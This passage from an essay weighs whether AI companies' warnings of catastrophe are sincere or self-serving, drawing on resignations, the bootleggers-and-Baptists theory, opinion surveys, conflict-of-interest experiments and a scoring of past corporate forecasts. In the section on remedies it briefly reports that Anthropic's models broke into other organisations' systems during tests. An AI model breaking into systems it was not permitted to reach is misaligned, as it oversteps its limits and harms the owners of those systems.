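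Alexander's third argument is that the plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business. He is probably right about the plot to capture regulators, given the events of the last year. His argument is weaker for advertising, since Singh, who analyses technology companies for a living, thinks the danger helps them.

### What people gave up

Several people have left AI companies and then warned about them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions.

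These resignations are costly signals. Suppose that 10 percent of researchers who were truly frightened would risk that much money, and only 0.5 percent of those who weren't. A frightened researcher would then be 20 times as likely to resign the way Kokotajlo did, so a resignation like his would be very good evidence of fear. Staying would be almost no evidence of calm, because 90 percent of the frightened researchers would stay too. These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible numbers would make the resignations evidence of what the people who resigned believe.

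The resignations are weaker evidence about whether AI is that dangerous, since a person can give up a fortune over a mistaken belief. They are also little evidence of whether the executives who stayed and kept their shares are sincere. But they make it harder to treat the September warnings as a company's campaign, because Coxon was attacking Anthropic and Amodei had to respond.

Anthropic has suffered for one of its positions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the label in September by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a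 federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The stated cause of this dispute was disagreement over what a customer may do with today's models, although people sometimes cite it as proof that Anthropic suffers for its warnings. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* identifies three central questions: whether the military may use language models in lethal autonomous weapons, what rules should govern their use in intelligence work, and what a contract for "any lawful use" allows. Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's terms and continued to warn about extinction, or refused them without ever mentioning it. The dispute is therefore good evidence that the company will lose business over some of its principles, but only indirect evidence that it means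 its warnings. The California ruling does suggest that an AI company can suffer heavily for speaking out.

The dispute is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic was using fear to become one of a few favoured suppliers, because a company with that aim would have signed the contract.

### Sincere people with interests

Many critics can accept nearly everything Alexander says about sincerity. Jacobin doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but it objects to the conclusion their belief leads to, which is that if AI is going to be dangerous, conscientious people had better build it before worse people do. On this reasoning, the fear is a reason to have an AI business rather than an objection to it.

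Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to another of Alexander's essays. Alexander had argued against the view that worried staff should quit at once and raise the alarm. He wanted to keep open a different plan, in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin argues that this is the same in practice as the open jingoism of some American technologists. Supporters of both say that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore accelerate. The comparison is a little unfair to Alexander, who still supports a worldwide pause, but it describes a real temptation. People who sincerely believe that the world is safer if their company wins have a strong reason to exaggerate in its favour, and may not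 feel dishonest doing so.

AI companies also attract people who already believe in the technology. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young researchers think transformative AI is close, and that half of these go to work at frontier companies, compared with 5 percent of the other 800. The companies then employ 100 believers and 40 doubters. About 71 percent of their staff hold a view that only 20 percent of researchers share, even though all of them are sincere and none has learned anything on the job. The same warning from a hundred employees is therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent warnings would be. The survey of 1,580 avoids most of this problem, but not all of it, because people who expect little from AI are less likely to go into AI research at all.

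An old and sincere belief also leaves the company free to decide when to voice it, how loudly, and what to ask for.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and selfish people can end up supporting the same law. Some American states used to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day each week. Yandle used the example to explain rules he had seen as a government economist. He later called the theory "novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

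The Baptists and the bootleggers don't have to meet or even like each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers have money at stake. Under the theory as the Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience* states it, a regulation needs both kinds of support to emerge and endure. That seems too strong. Congress broke up the electricity holding companies in 1935 despite the industry's bitter opposition, though some other business may have gained.

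Yandle has applied his "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI. In Reason, he compared Altman's 2023 request for licences to Elizabeth I's grant of printing rights to members of a guild, and said that Altman's appeal to the survival of a people or their way of life supplied the moral argument, the Baptist part. Bootleggers and Baptists were separate groups, but the head of an AI company can have both motives, which makes it harder for the audience to tell whether moral concern or commercial interest explains a particular clause of a proposal.

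One way to judge whether a company's warnings serve its own interests is to see whether independent campaigners support the legislation it drafts. Anthropic's leaked draft bill failed that test, angering many people who fully shared the company's fears. Merchant (2026), who distrusts all the AI companies' plans for the public good, called it "a bad joke" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial sacrifice, and found the bill stronger than the rival FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. But it would have overridden so much state law that he could not say it was clearly better than no bill.

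The "bootleggers and Baptists" model doesn't help determine whether the danger is real, since alcohol did the same damage to people's livers no matter how much bootleggers earned on Sundays.

### Origin, effect and remedy

None of the three accounts explains where the warnings came from. Amodei was worried years before he had a company to promote, and most of the worried researchers in the survey have never had one. Self-interest may still have affected when and how often executives repeated the warnings.

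Warnings of catastrophe may advertise the companies that give them, but the effect is probably small, and nobody has measured it. Evidence that the warnings distract from other problems is hard to find in laws or elections, though the effect may exist in how governments divide their staff and money. The possibility that they create a barrier to competitors deserves the most attention, even though the companies have not obtained a federal licence. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few companies. That could happen even if everyone who spread the fear was honest and the fear was justified.

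A true warning can therefore come with a bad remedy, and people who believe the warning have the most reason to check the remedy. The leaked draft, for example, would have made the government wait until a disaster was imminent, which is very late if the chance of extinction is anywhere near Amodei's own estimate. Independent evaluators with real access would be worth having even if that chance were tiny, because Anthropic's models have already broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

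## Surveys and experiments on how audiences respond

People disagree about whether AI companies' warnings work as advertising, and about how the Futurama affected highways. The answers depend partly on how audiences responded. Pollsters asked visitors to the 1939 World's Fair which exhibits they liked. Researchers have since asked people what they expect from AI and whom they trust to run it, and have tested how well listeners take an adviser's self-interest into account.

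### What visitors liked in 1939

Fairgoers told Gallup in May 1939 that General Motors had the most interesting exhibit. The Democracity model came second, AT&T third and Ford fourth, followed by the Soviet building, the British building and the railroad exhibit. In another survey, 1,000 people leaving the Fair gave General Motors 39.4 points and Ford, in second place, 8.5. General Motors came first in both surveys, which may have differed on second place because they covered different exhibits or different months.

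Neither result shows that visitors believed what they saw. Americans could find the Soviet building interesting without wanting to live under Stalin. At AT&T's exhibit, they listened in on other visitors' telephone calls to friends back home, which was entertaining but had little to do with the future. Visitors could also enjoy General Motors' simulated flight over the America of 1960 without expecting its roads to be built or wanting to pay for them.

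To find out what the Futurama changed, a pollster would have had to ask whether people expected express highways by 1960, whether they wanted them, and whether they would accept a higher gasoline tax to get them. Someone might well have answered yes to the first two questions and no to the third.

The best way to measure the ride's effect would have been to stop 2,000 people at the gate and pick half of them at random. That half would have received a pass to the front of the Futurama queue, and the rest a pass to another popular exhibit. If 60 percent of the first group later favoured the tax and 55 percent of the second did, the pollster could have attributed about five points of support to the ride. Asking again six months later would have shown whether the effect lasted. Asking riders these questions only before and after the ride would not have isolated its effect, because they also saw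 other exhibits and read the newspapers. Comparing riders with other visitors would have been misleading, because people who queued for an hour to see General Motors' exhibit probably liked cars already.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard both before and after the event. Neither of the 1939 polls made this comparison. But people who choose to attend such an event may respond differently from people who stay at home.

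### Disliking AI and believing in it

Poll results on AI vary a great deal with the wording of the question, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys. All five found more negative views than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 percent said more good and 55 percent said more harm. A company and its critics could therefore each cite a good survey and give very different impressions of how many people like AI.

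When Pew first asked its question in 2021, Americans concerned about AI outnumbered those excited about it by about two to one. By 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. Altman and Amodei published their hopeful essays during those years. The essays did not win the public over, although opinion of AI might have worsened more without them.

Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. He concludes that most Americans believe this risk exists. He may be right, but "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give when a pollster has just raised the possibility of human extinction. The 38 percent who said they were very concerned are a safer measure of real worry.

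Many Americans seem to believe much of what AI companies predict but not to want to live through it. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an index of feeling about AI, based on responses from more than 7,300 adults in October. The index stood at 42 out of 100, on the negative side of the scale. People still expected AI to make the economy grow, but not to create jobs.

In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling firm YouGov. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43 percent trusted independent experts. More respondents also trusted government and international bodies than trusted the companies.

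This question was about power, not honesty or accuracy. A patient may refuse to let a drug company choose their prescription but still believe its trial results. The 15 percent figure is more believable coming from Anthropic because it is unfavorable to the company. However, the survey also found that over 70 percent wanted government to play a role in regulating AI, which suits Anthropic because it campaigns for regulation.

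YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, and Roser leaves all such surveys out of his comparison. He cites a poll of volunteers in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent did. A sample of 51,993 removes nearly all the error due to chance, but it doesn't reduce the error due to who signs up. Even so, the panel would have to be very unrepresentative for only 15 percent of it to trust an industry that was popular with the public.

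### Anthropic's staff and the public

In another survey, from August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions. They largely agreed about what AI could already do, but not about what it would be able to do in the future. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults.

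A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives more detail on the methods. The 10,980 adults came from another panel of volunteers, and half of them answered about 2027 instead of 2030, so the 39 percent comes from about half the sample. Depending on the question, between 12 and 21 percent of the adults said they didn't know, and the researchers left them out of the results. If the Nobel question was typical, only 31 to 34 percent of everyone asked expected such a discovery. The 1,334 staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. When the pollsters repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the 39 percent rose to 44. These details could change the gap by several points, which is small compared with its total of 52 points.

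The survey also asked people how much of their own work AI could do by 2030. Staff said 75 percent on average, and employed adults said 28 percent. Both groups could be right, because many people at Anthropic write software, while the American workforce includes nurses and roofers. But they cannot both be right about whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which nearly all of the staff expected and most of the public did not.

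Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to different experience of AI. Among adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said a task took a quarter of the time or less with its help, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff. The two groups reasoned similarly about unemployment. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected more joblessness. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, summarizes the finding as a difference in what the groups have seen rather than in how they think.

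The staff's knowledge of AI is probably part of the explanation. But people who expected a great deal from AI were also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and once there they had money and careers at stake. Knowledge, self-selection and self-interest would all push the staff's answer towards 91 percent, and the survey cannot separate them. Anthropic could survey new recruits before they start and again a year later to see how much of their optimism they brought with them. Comparing its staff with equally heavy users of AI at companies that don't sell it would help to isolate the effect of having a stake.

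Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, described a similar gap between AI experts and the public in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. The experts were far more optimistic, while the public feared that AI would weaken people's abilities and prove impossible to control. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's staff were simply repeating the company's position, though AI experts have also chosen to devote their careers to the technology.

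The study's most striking numbers come from Anthropic's own economic model, which the researchers used to convert each person's answers into a rate of American growth in 2030. The result was 5.4 percent for the median adult and 17.1 percent for the median member of staff. Nobody in either group had forecast those rates, and a different model would have given different ones.

### What headlines about catastrophe do

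Surveys record people's opinions but not what caused them. To find the cause, researchers need to randomly assign people to see different messages. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm.

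Hoes and Gilardi had each participant read either five headlines with short introductions or none. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI wiping out humanity, present problems such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ between groups only in content. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

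The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read none. The last column gives results from the third experiment, an attempt to replicate the earlier findings with 4,800 participants.

| Rating | First result | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, unclear |
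| Seriousness of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, no clear effect |

As expected, the extinction headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the same question, the result was too uncertain to show an effect. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms was a drop of 0.42 in how serious those harms seemed. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look convincing by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard of evidence, and it disappeared in a larger repeat of the experiment.

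The paper's title is a little more definite than its results, but the results do count against the idea that frightening headlines make individual readers care less about bias or job losses. Participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

The distraction argument also concerns institutions, about which the experiments provide much less evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The participants also answered immediately after reading five headlines, which is very different from hearing about extinction for three years.

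Hoes and Gilardi also presented every headline as coming from the same newspaper, so they could not test whether a warning from an AI company persuades people more or less than the same warning from a university. A researcher could test this by showing everyone the same forecast and randomly attributing it to Anthropic, a university or no one. If Anthropic's name made the forecast less persuasive, readers would be discounting it. It would be harder to judge whether they were discounting it by the right amount, because that depends on how accurate the company's forecasts are.

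### Advisers with something to gain

Researchers can judge how much people should discount biased advice when they know the true answer. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess how much money was in a jar of coins after seeing it briefly from a distance. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses, and each received a suggested figure from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers were paid for high guesses were told so.

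The warning made guesses less accurate, because advisers exaggerated more when they knew that the guesser had been told of their interest, and guessers did not lower the suggested figure enough to make up for it. As an invented example, suppose a jar holds $18. An adviser whose interest is secret suggests $22, and the guesser takes off $1 and says $21. An adviser whose interest is known suggests $26, and the guesser takes off $3 and says $23, which is further from the truth despite the larger reduction.

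The advisers had two reasons to exaggerate more, according to Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They expected the guesser to mark down their figure, so they raised it first, much as a biased speaker does in Crawford and Sobel's model. They also felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. Unlike the audience in Crawford and Sobel's model, the guessers were fooled on average.

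Cain offers several explanations for this. People tend to think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, so they underestimate how often advisers sincerely convince themselves of a convenient view. They also make exceptions for people they know. In one study he cites, many patients accepted that gifts from drug companies might influence doctors, but few could imagine gifts influencing their own doctor. Admitting an interest can also make an adviser look candid. Amodei's remark that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they discuss benefits may have had this effect on some readers, whether he intended it or not.

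Cain and his co-authors reported four more studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers again exaggerated for both reasons, and listeners again corrected too little. It helped to show people biased and unbiased advice together, so that they could see how far apart the two were.

Other experiments have produced results more favorable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, penalties and professional norms can reduce or remove the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Although Cain was defending his own earlier findings, the objection is a good one, because it is much harder to correct for an honest enthusiast than for a known liar.

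In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They too found that compulsory disclosure can make things worse, and concluded that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Policymakers have taken little notice of this research. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, whatever else it contains.

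### Stock analysts and their readers

Like participants in the coin-jar experiment, investors get advice from people with a conflict of interest. Stock analysts at investment banks tell the public which shares to buy, while their employers seek business from the companies that issued those shares. By the end of the 1990s, Cain reports, analysts were saying "buy" about fifty times as often as "sell". Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its shares a "buy" or "strong buy".

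Experienced investors learn to read stock analysts' recommendations one notch down, so that "hold" means "sell". In *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) used New York Stock Exchange trading records to test who does this. Large traders, mostly institutions, bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Small traders took the recommendations literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold".

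Large traders were also more sceptical when the analyst's bank had helped to sell the company's shares, but small traders treated all analysts alike. This mistake is fairly easy to excuse, because finding out which bank had worked for which company may have taken more effort than a small trade justified. Taking "hold" at face value is harder to excuse, because analysts hardly ever said "sell". In the working-paper version, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, the small traders' approach earned abnormally low returns.

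Analysts might have been deceiving their readers, or they might have been sincere optimists who ended up covering companies they admired. In a later paper, *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2009), Malmendier and Shanthikumar test these explanations by comparing an analyst's recommendation of a company with the same analyst's earnings forecast. A sincere optimist should be too hopeful in both, whereas an analyst who says "strong buy" but gives a sober forecast is probably telling small investors one thing and professionals another. The researchers found that this second pattern was common.

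Comparing Anthropic's essays with its prospectus is a similar but less exact test. An analyst's two statements concern the same company at the same moment, whereas Amodei assumed in his essay that everything would go right, and Anthropic had to list in its prospectus what could go wrong. A better test would compare the dates and growth rates an AI company gives the public with those it uses in its own budget.

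### From coin jars to forecasts about AI

The coin-jar experiments and the trading records both suggest that people without special knowledge correct too little for a speaker's interest. Readers of AI forecasts face a harder task in some ways, because they can hardly correct for a bias if they don't know its direction. The warned guessers knew that their adviser wanted a high number, but people disagree about which way an AI executive's interest points. Some think that warnings of disaster hurt the business, and others think they advertise it.

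Experience also helps less with AI. Anyone can count the coins in a jar, and large traders had seen thousands of recommendations succeed or fail, but readers cannot check a forecast for 2035 until then. Officials, with their staff and expert advisers, may resemble large traders more than small ones, but they have no comparable record to help them judge how much to discount a forecast.

The guessers also had no prior opinion of their adviser and depended on the adviser's view of the jar. Americans already distrust AI companies, so some may make the opposite mistake and treat a company's claim as a reason to believe the reverse, which is as serious an error as buying on every "buy". Neither the coin-jar guesses nor the trading records can show how common this is.

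The finding most likely to apply to companies' visions of the future is that an arbitrary number can sway people's estimates, since this effect doesn't depend on trust or money. In an experiment that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their telephone number, treated the sum as a date, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe (451). Their guesses leaned towards the date they had just calculated, although it was obviously meaningless.

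An AI company's forecast is probably harder to discount than an irrelevant number. A reader who hears Amodei's forecast that AI will fit a century of progress in biology into ten years, and cautiously halves it, still expects fifty years of progress in ten. That estimate could turn out to be good, but it's based on Amodei's number rather than any knowledge of biology.

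## How corporate forecasts have turned out

In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would soon write nearly all code. A technology blogger made a note to check the claim a year later, "suspecting it would make for a laugh". In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), the blogger concluded that Amodei had not been far off, though not exactly right. Many people collect forecasts they expect to laugh at, so the best-known ones are often the worst, which makes it hard to work out how often companies are right.

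### What a fair test needs

A forecast can only fail if it has a date, because something predicted for "one day" could always still happen. People also need to agree on how to judge the forecast before they know the result, or its supporters and critics will each pick the measure that suits them. Calculating a success rate requires a sample of forecasts that were not chosen because they failed.

Few corporate visions meet these conditions. The Futurama had a date, 1960, but nobody agreed on a test in advance. General Motors also made a film in 1956 about driving in 1976, which people still watch partly because it is funny, as the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Watch General Motors' Hilarious 1956 Movie on Smart Roads* shows. Any score for these old visions is therefore rough, and averaging them into a success rate would be a mistake.

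### General Motors' 1960

| The Futurama's 1960 | The real 1960 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Express motorways across the country | About 10,000 of the planned 41,000 miles of Interstate were open | Partly right |
| Families in single-family homes who drive everywhere | About 31 percent of Americans lived in suburbs, up from 15 percent in 1940 | Right |
| Seven lanes in each direction | Usually two | Wrong |
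| Speeds of 50, 75 and 100 miles an hour | Engineers designed the Interstates for 50 to 70 | Mostly wrong |
| Control towers that told drivers by radio when to change lanes | None | Wrong |
| Cities rebuilt without slums | Large slums in most big cities | Wrong |

General Motors correctly predicted how Americans would want to live, but not how the roads would work. The motorways it forecast were built, though most of the network opened in the 1960s and 1970s, and the company had campaigned for them. The 100-mile-an-hour lanes were never built, and the highest speed limit in the country today is 85 miles an hour, on a toll road in Texas.

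The exhibit's narrator explained that planners had routed the expressways through slums wherever they could, to get rid of them. Governments later built highways this way in many cities and forced hundreds of thousands of households, many of them Black, to move. This did not rid the cities of slums.

The exhibit also promised a city "replanned around a highly developed modern traffic system" (quoted in Miller). American cities were replanned around traffic, but they still have traffic jams. Safety improved more than congestion did. About 36,000 people died on American roads in 1960, slightly more than in 1939, but Americans were driving so much more that deaths per mile had fallen by over half.

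Miller McClintock estimated that better streets would sell another 5 to 10 million cars. This was much too low, since the number of cars had more than doubled to over 60 million by 1960. McClintock gave no date and could not have foreseen the baby boom, so the estimate does not quite count as a failed forecast, but it shows that people who gain from a technology can underestimate it.

### The road that does the thinking

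In the 1956 film, a family is stuck in traffic and the teenage son imagines driving twenty years in the future. Their car becomes a gas-turbine Firebird. The driver talks by radio to a uniformed "Autoway Safety Authority" director in a glass tower.

By 1976, no tower directed traffic and nobody could buy a turbine car, although Chrysler had lent about fifty to ordinary drivers in the 1960s. According to IEEE Spectrum, Alain Kornhauser of Princeton uses General Motors' film to illustrate one of two approaches to automatic driving, in which equipment in the road controls the car. Today's driverless cars mostly rely on equipment on board. General Motors' version would have needed a lot of public spending on roads.

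Another General Motors film from the same year, *Design for Dreaming*, shows a kitchen with central controls and a screen that displays the finished recipe. People now look up recipes on screens in their kitchens every day. The film's kitchen was a better forecast than its car, though it was several decades early.

### The Picturephone and the reactor

AT&T showed its Picturephone, a telephone with a small screen and camera, at the 1964 New York World's Fair. When it began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970, for $160 a month, its executives expected about a million sets to be in use by 1980. Only a few hundred customers ever signed up. One reason was that, as Theodore Vail had recognized, a telephone is worth little when there is hardly anyone to call on it.

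Video calls are now routine and often free. AT&T was right that people would want to see each other on calls, but wrong about the date, the price and the device. An investor who bought AT&T shares because of the Picturephone would not have profited from it, even though the idea was good.

The promises about nuclear costs have proved less accurate. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times the first estimate, even leaving out inflation and interest. General Electric had expected costs to fall with experience, but the plants begun in the mid-1970s exceeded their estimates by more than those begun in 1966. The latest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than double their budget.

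Government forecasters did poorly too. The Atomic Energy Commission, which sold no reactors but whose job included promoting them, had suggested that nuclear power could supply half of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share that year was about a fifth.

### Dated promises of driverless cars

Sergey Brin of Google said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. His forecast was close. Google's car project, by then called Waymo, began giving rides to volunteers around Phoenix in April 2017, with an employee behind the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020.

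Ford, General Motors and Tesla all missed their targets for self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a fully autonomous car for ride services by 2021, but Argo AI, the company it had backed to develop the technology, closed in 2022. General Motors planned a 2019 launch of robotaxis in big cities. Its Cruise division began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in each.

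These promises are famous mainly because they failed, so a full list might make carmakers look better. Driverless cars are now in commercial use, though. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, and Baidu runs a similar service in China.

### Norton's argument

The historian Peter Norton wrote *Autonorama* before most of this happened. Resilience's *‘Zero crashes, zero congestion, zero emissions’* (2021) summarises his argument that the car industry has shown the public a trouble-free future for a hundred years, always about 20 years away. In Norton's words, "the promise of future perfection can buy tolerance of present affliction". Governments could not build roads fast enough to relieve drivers in any given year, so carmakers, oil companies and road builders offered an ideal future to keep people patient.

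Norton thinks the industry has renewed the Futurama's promise whenever people stopped believing the previous version. In 1958 an episode of *Disneyland* sponsored by the Portland Cement Association showed a family relaxing while electronics drove the car. A 1961 advertising campaign in Pennsylvania promised an end to car accidents "someday". General Motors built a second Futurama for the 1964 fair, and in the 1990s the industry promoted "smart highways". By then, Norton writes, after four decades and $100 billion of road building, General Motors was complaining that congestion was worse than ever and wanted more public spending.

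The driverless taxi services now running are evidence against the idea that carmakers profited from keeping automatic driving just out of reach. If they had, they should have talked about the technology and spent little on it. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, its driverless taxi company, before giving up, which looks much more like a serious attempt that failed. The first large American service came from Alphabet, which doesn't sell cars or build roads. That might suggest that carmakers had less reason to succeed, but it also shows that driverless cars were achievable.

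Norton has a stronger case about the perfect traffic that was supposed to come with automatic driving. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, according to a company study. The researchers work for Waymo, but the crashes are on file with a federal regulator. The cars are also electric, so they have no exhaust. But a driverless taxi takes up as much road as any other car and drives around empty between passengers, so there is no reason to expect it to end congestion.

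His best evidence is the car industry's response to charging drivers for using busy roads at busy times. Resilience reports that American carmakers did not embrace these charges, which can reduce congestion but don't encourage anyone to buy a car. By the 1990s drivers could be charged electronically, and European cities have used such charges successfully. New York only began charging drivers to enter lower Manhattan in January 2025.

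It is harder to show that the promises kept people buying cars. Families in the new suburbs needed a car whatever they had seen at a fair, and the promise of a far better car might even have persuaded some buyers to wait. To test this, a researcher would need to compare car purchases or support for road spending between similar people who had and had not seen the promises.

### A larger sample

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Their list is a better sample than a collection of famous blunders because they published all of it before anyone knew the results. In a 2002 assessment, Richard Albright judged about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications to be correct, but fewer than half in every other field.

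Kahn and Wiener were not selling any of these technologies, so their mistakes show how badly people can do without a commercial interest. A company that gets half of its forecasts right may be doing no worse than they did. Finding out whether companies do worse in general would require scoring them and independent forecasters on the same questions over the same years. Accuracy may depend more on the field than on who makes the forecast. Computers, for example, were unusually easy to predict because they kept getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades.

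Much smaller lists are now appearing for AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by August and marked one correct, a prediction that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It credits that prediction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does not sell AI models. Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman made three of the four forecasts that missed. Five forecasts is a very small sample, and the Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

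Whether the fourth miss counts as one depends on the test used. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger marks this wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. That increase is good evidence that Hinton gave bad career advice, but it doesn't show whether he was wrong about how well the software would read scans.

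### AI has moved faster than most people expected

The broadest scoring of recent AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), covers about 18 months. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

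| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
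| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd underestimated the two test scores, and most of the other forecasters, who were less optimistic, underestimated them by more. Todd had not expected models to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath until 2030.

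AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics sooner than nearly everyone expected. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve such a problem, for example one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solved one, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

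Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10 percent is to 20 percent, not 12.

The numbers are easy to check, though he had some reason to welcome this result, having argued publicly in 2025 that AI might match humans by 2030. A stronger objection is that the forecasts are not independent. Test scores and revenue all depend on how fast the same few models improve, so one wrong guess about that would make many forecasts wrong at once. The period is also short and may have been an unusually good one for AI.

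Some people with nothing to sell were too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described AI taking over its own development within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75 percent. At the revised rate, something the scenario expected after 12 months takes 16. Revenue, however, was higher than predicted. In the scenario, the largest AI company had annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion.

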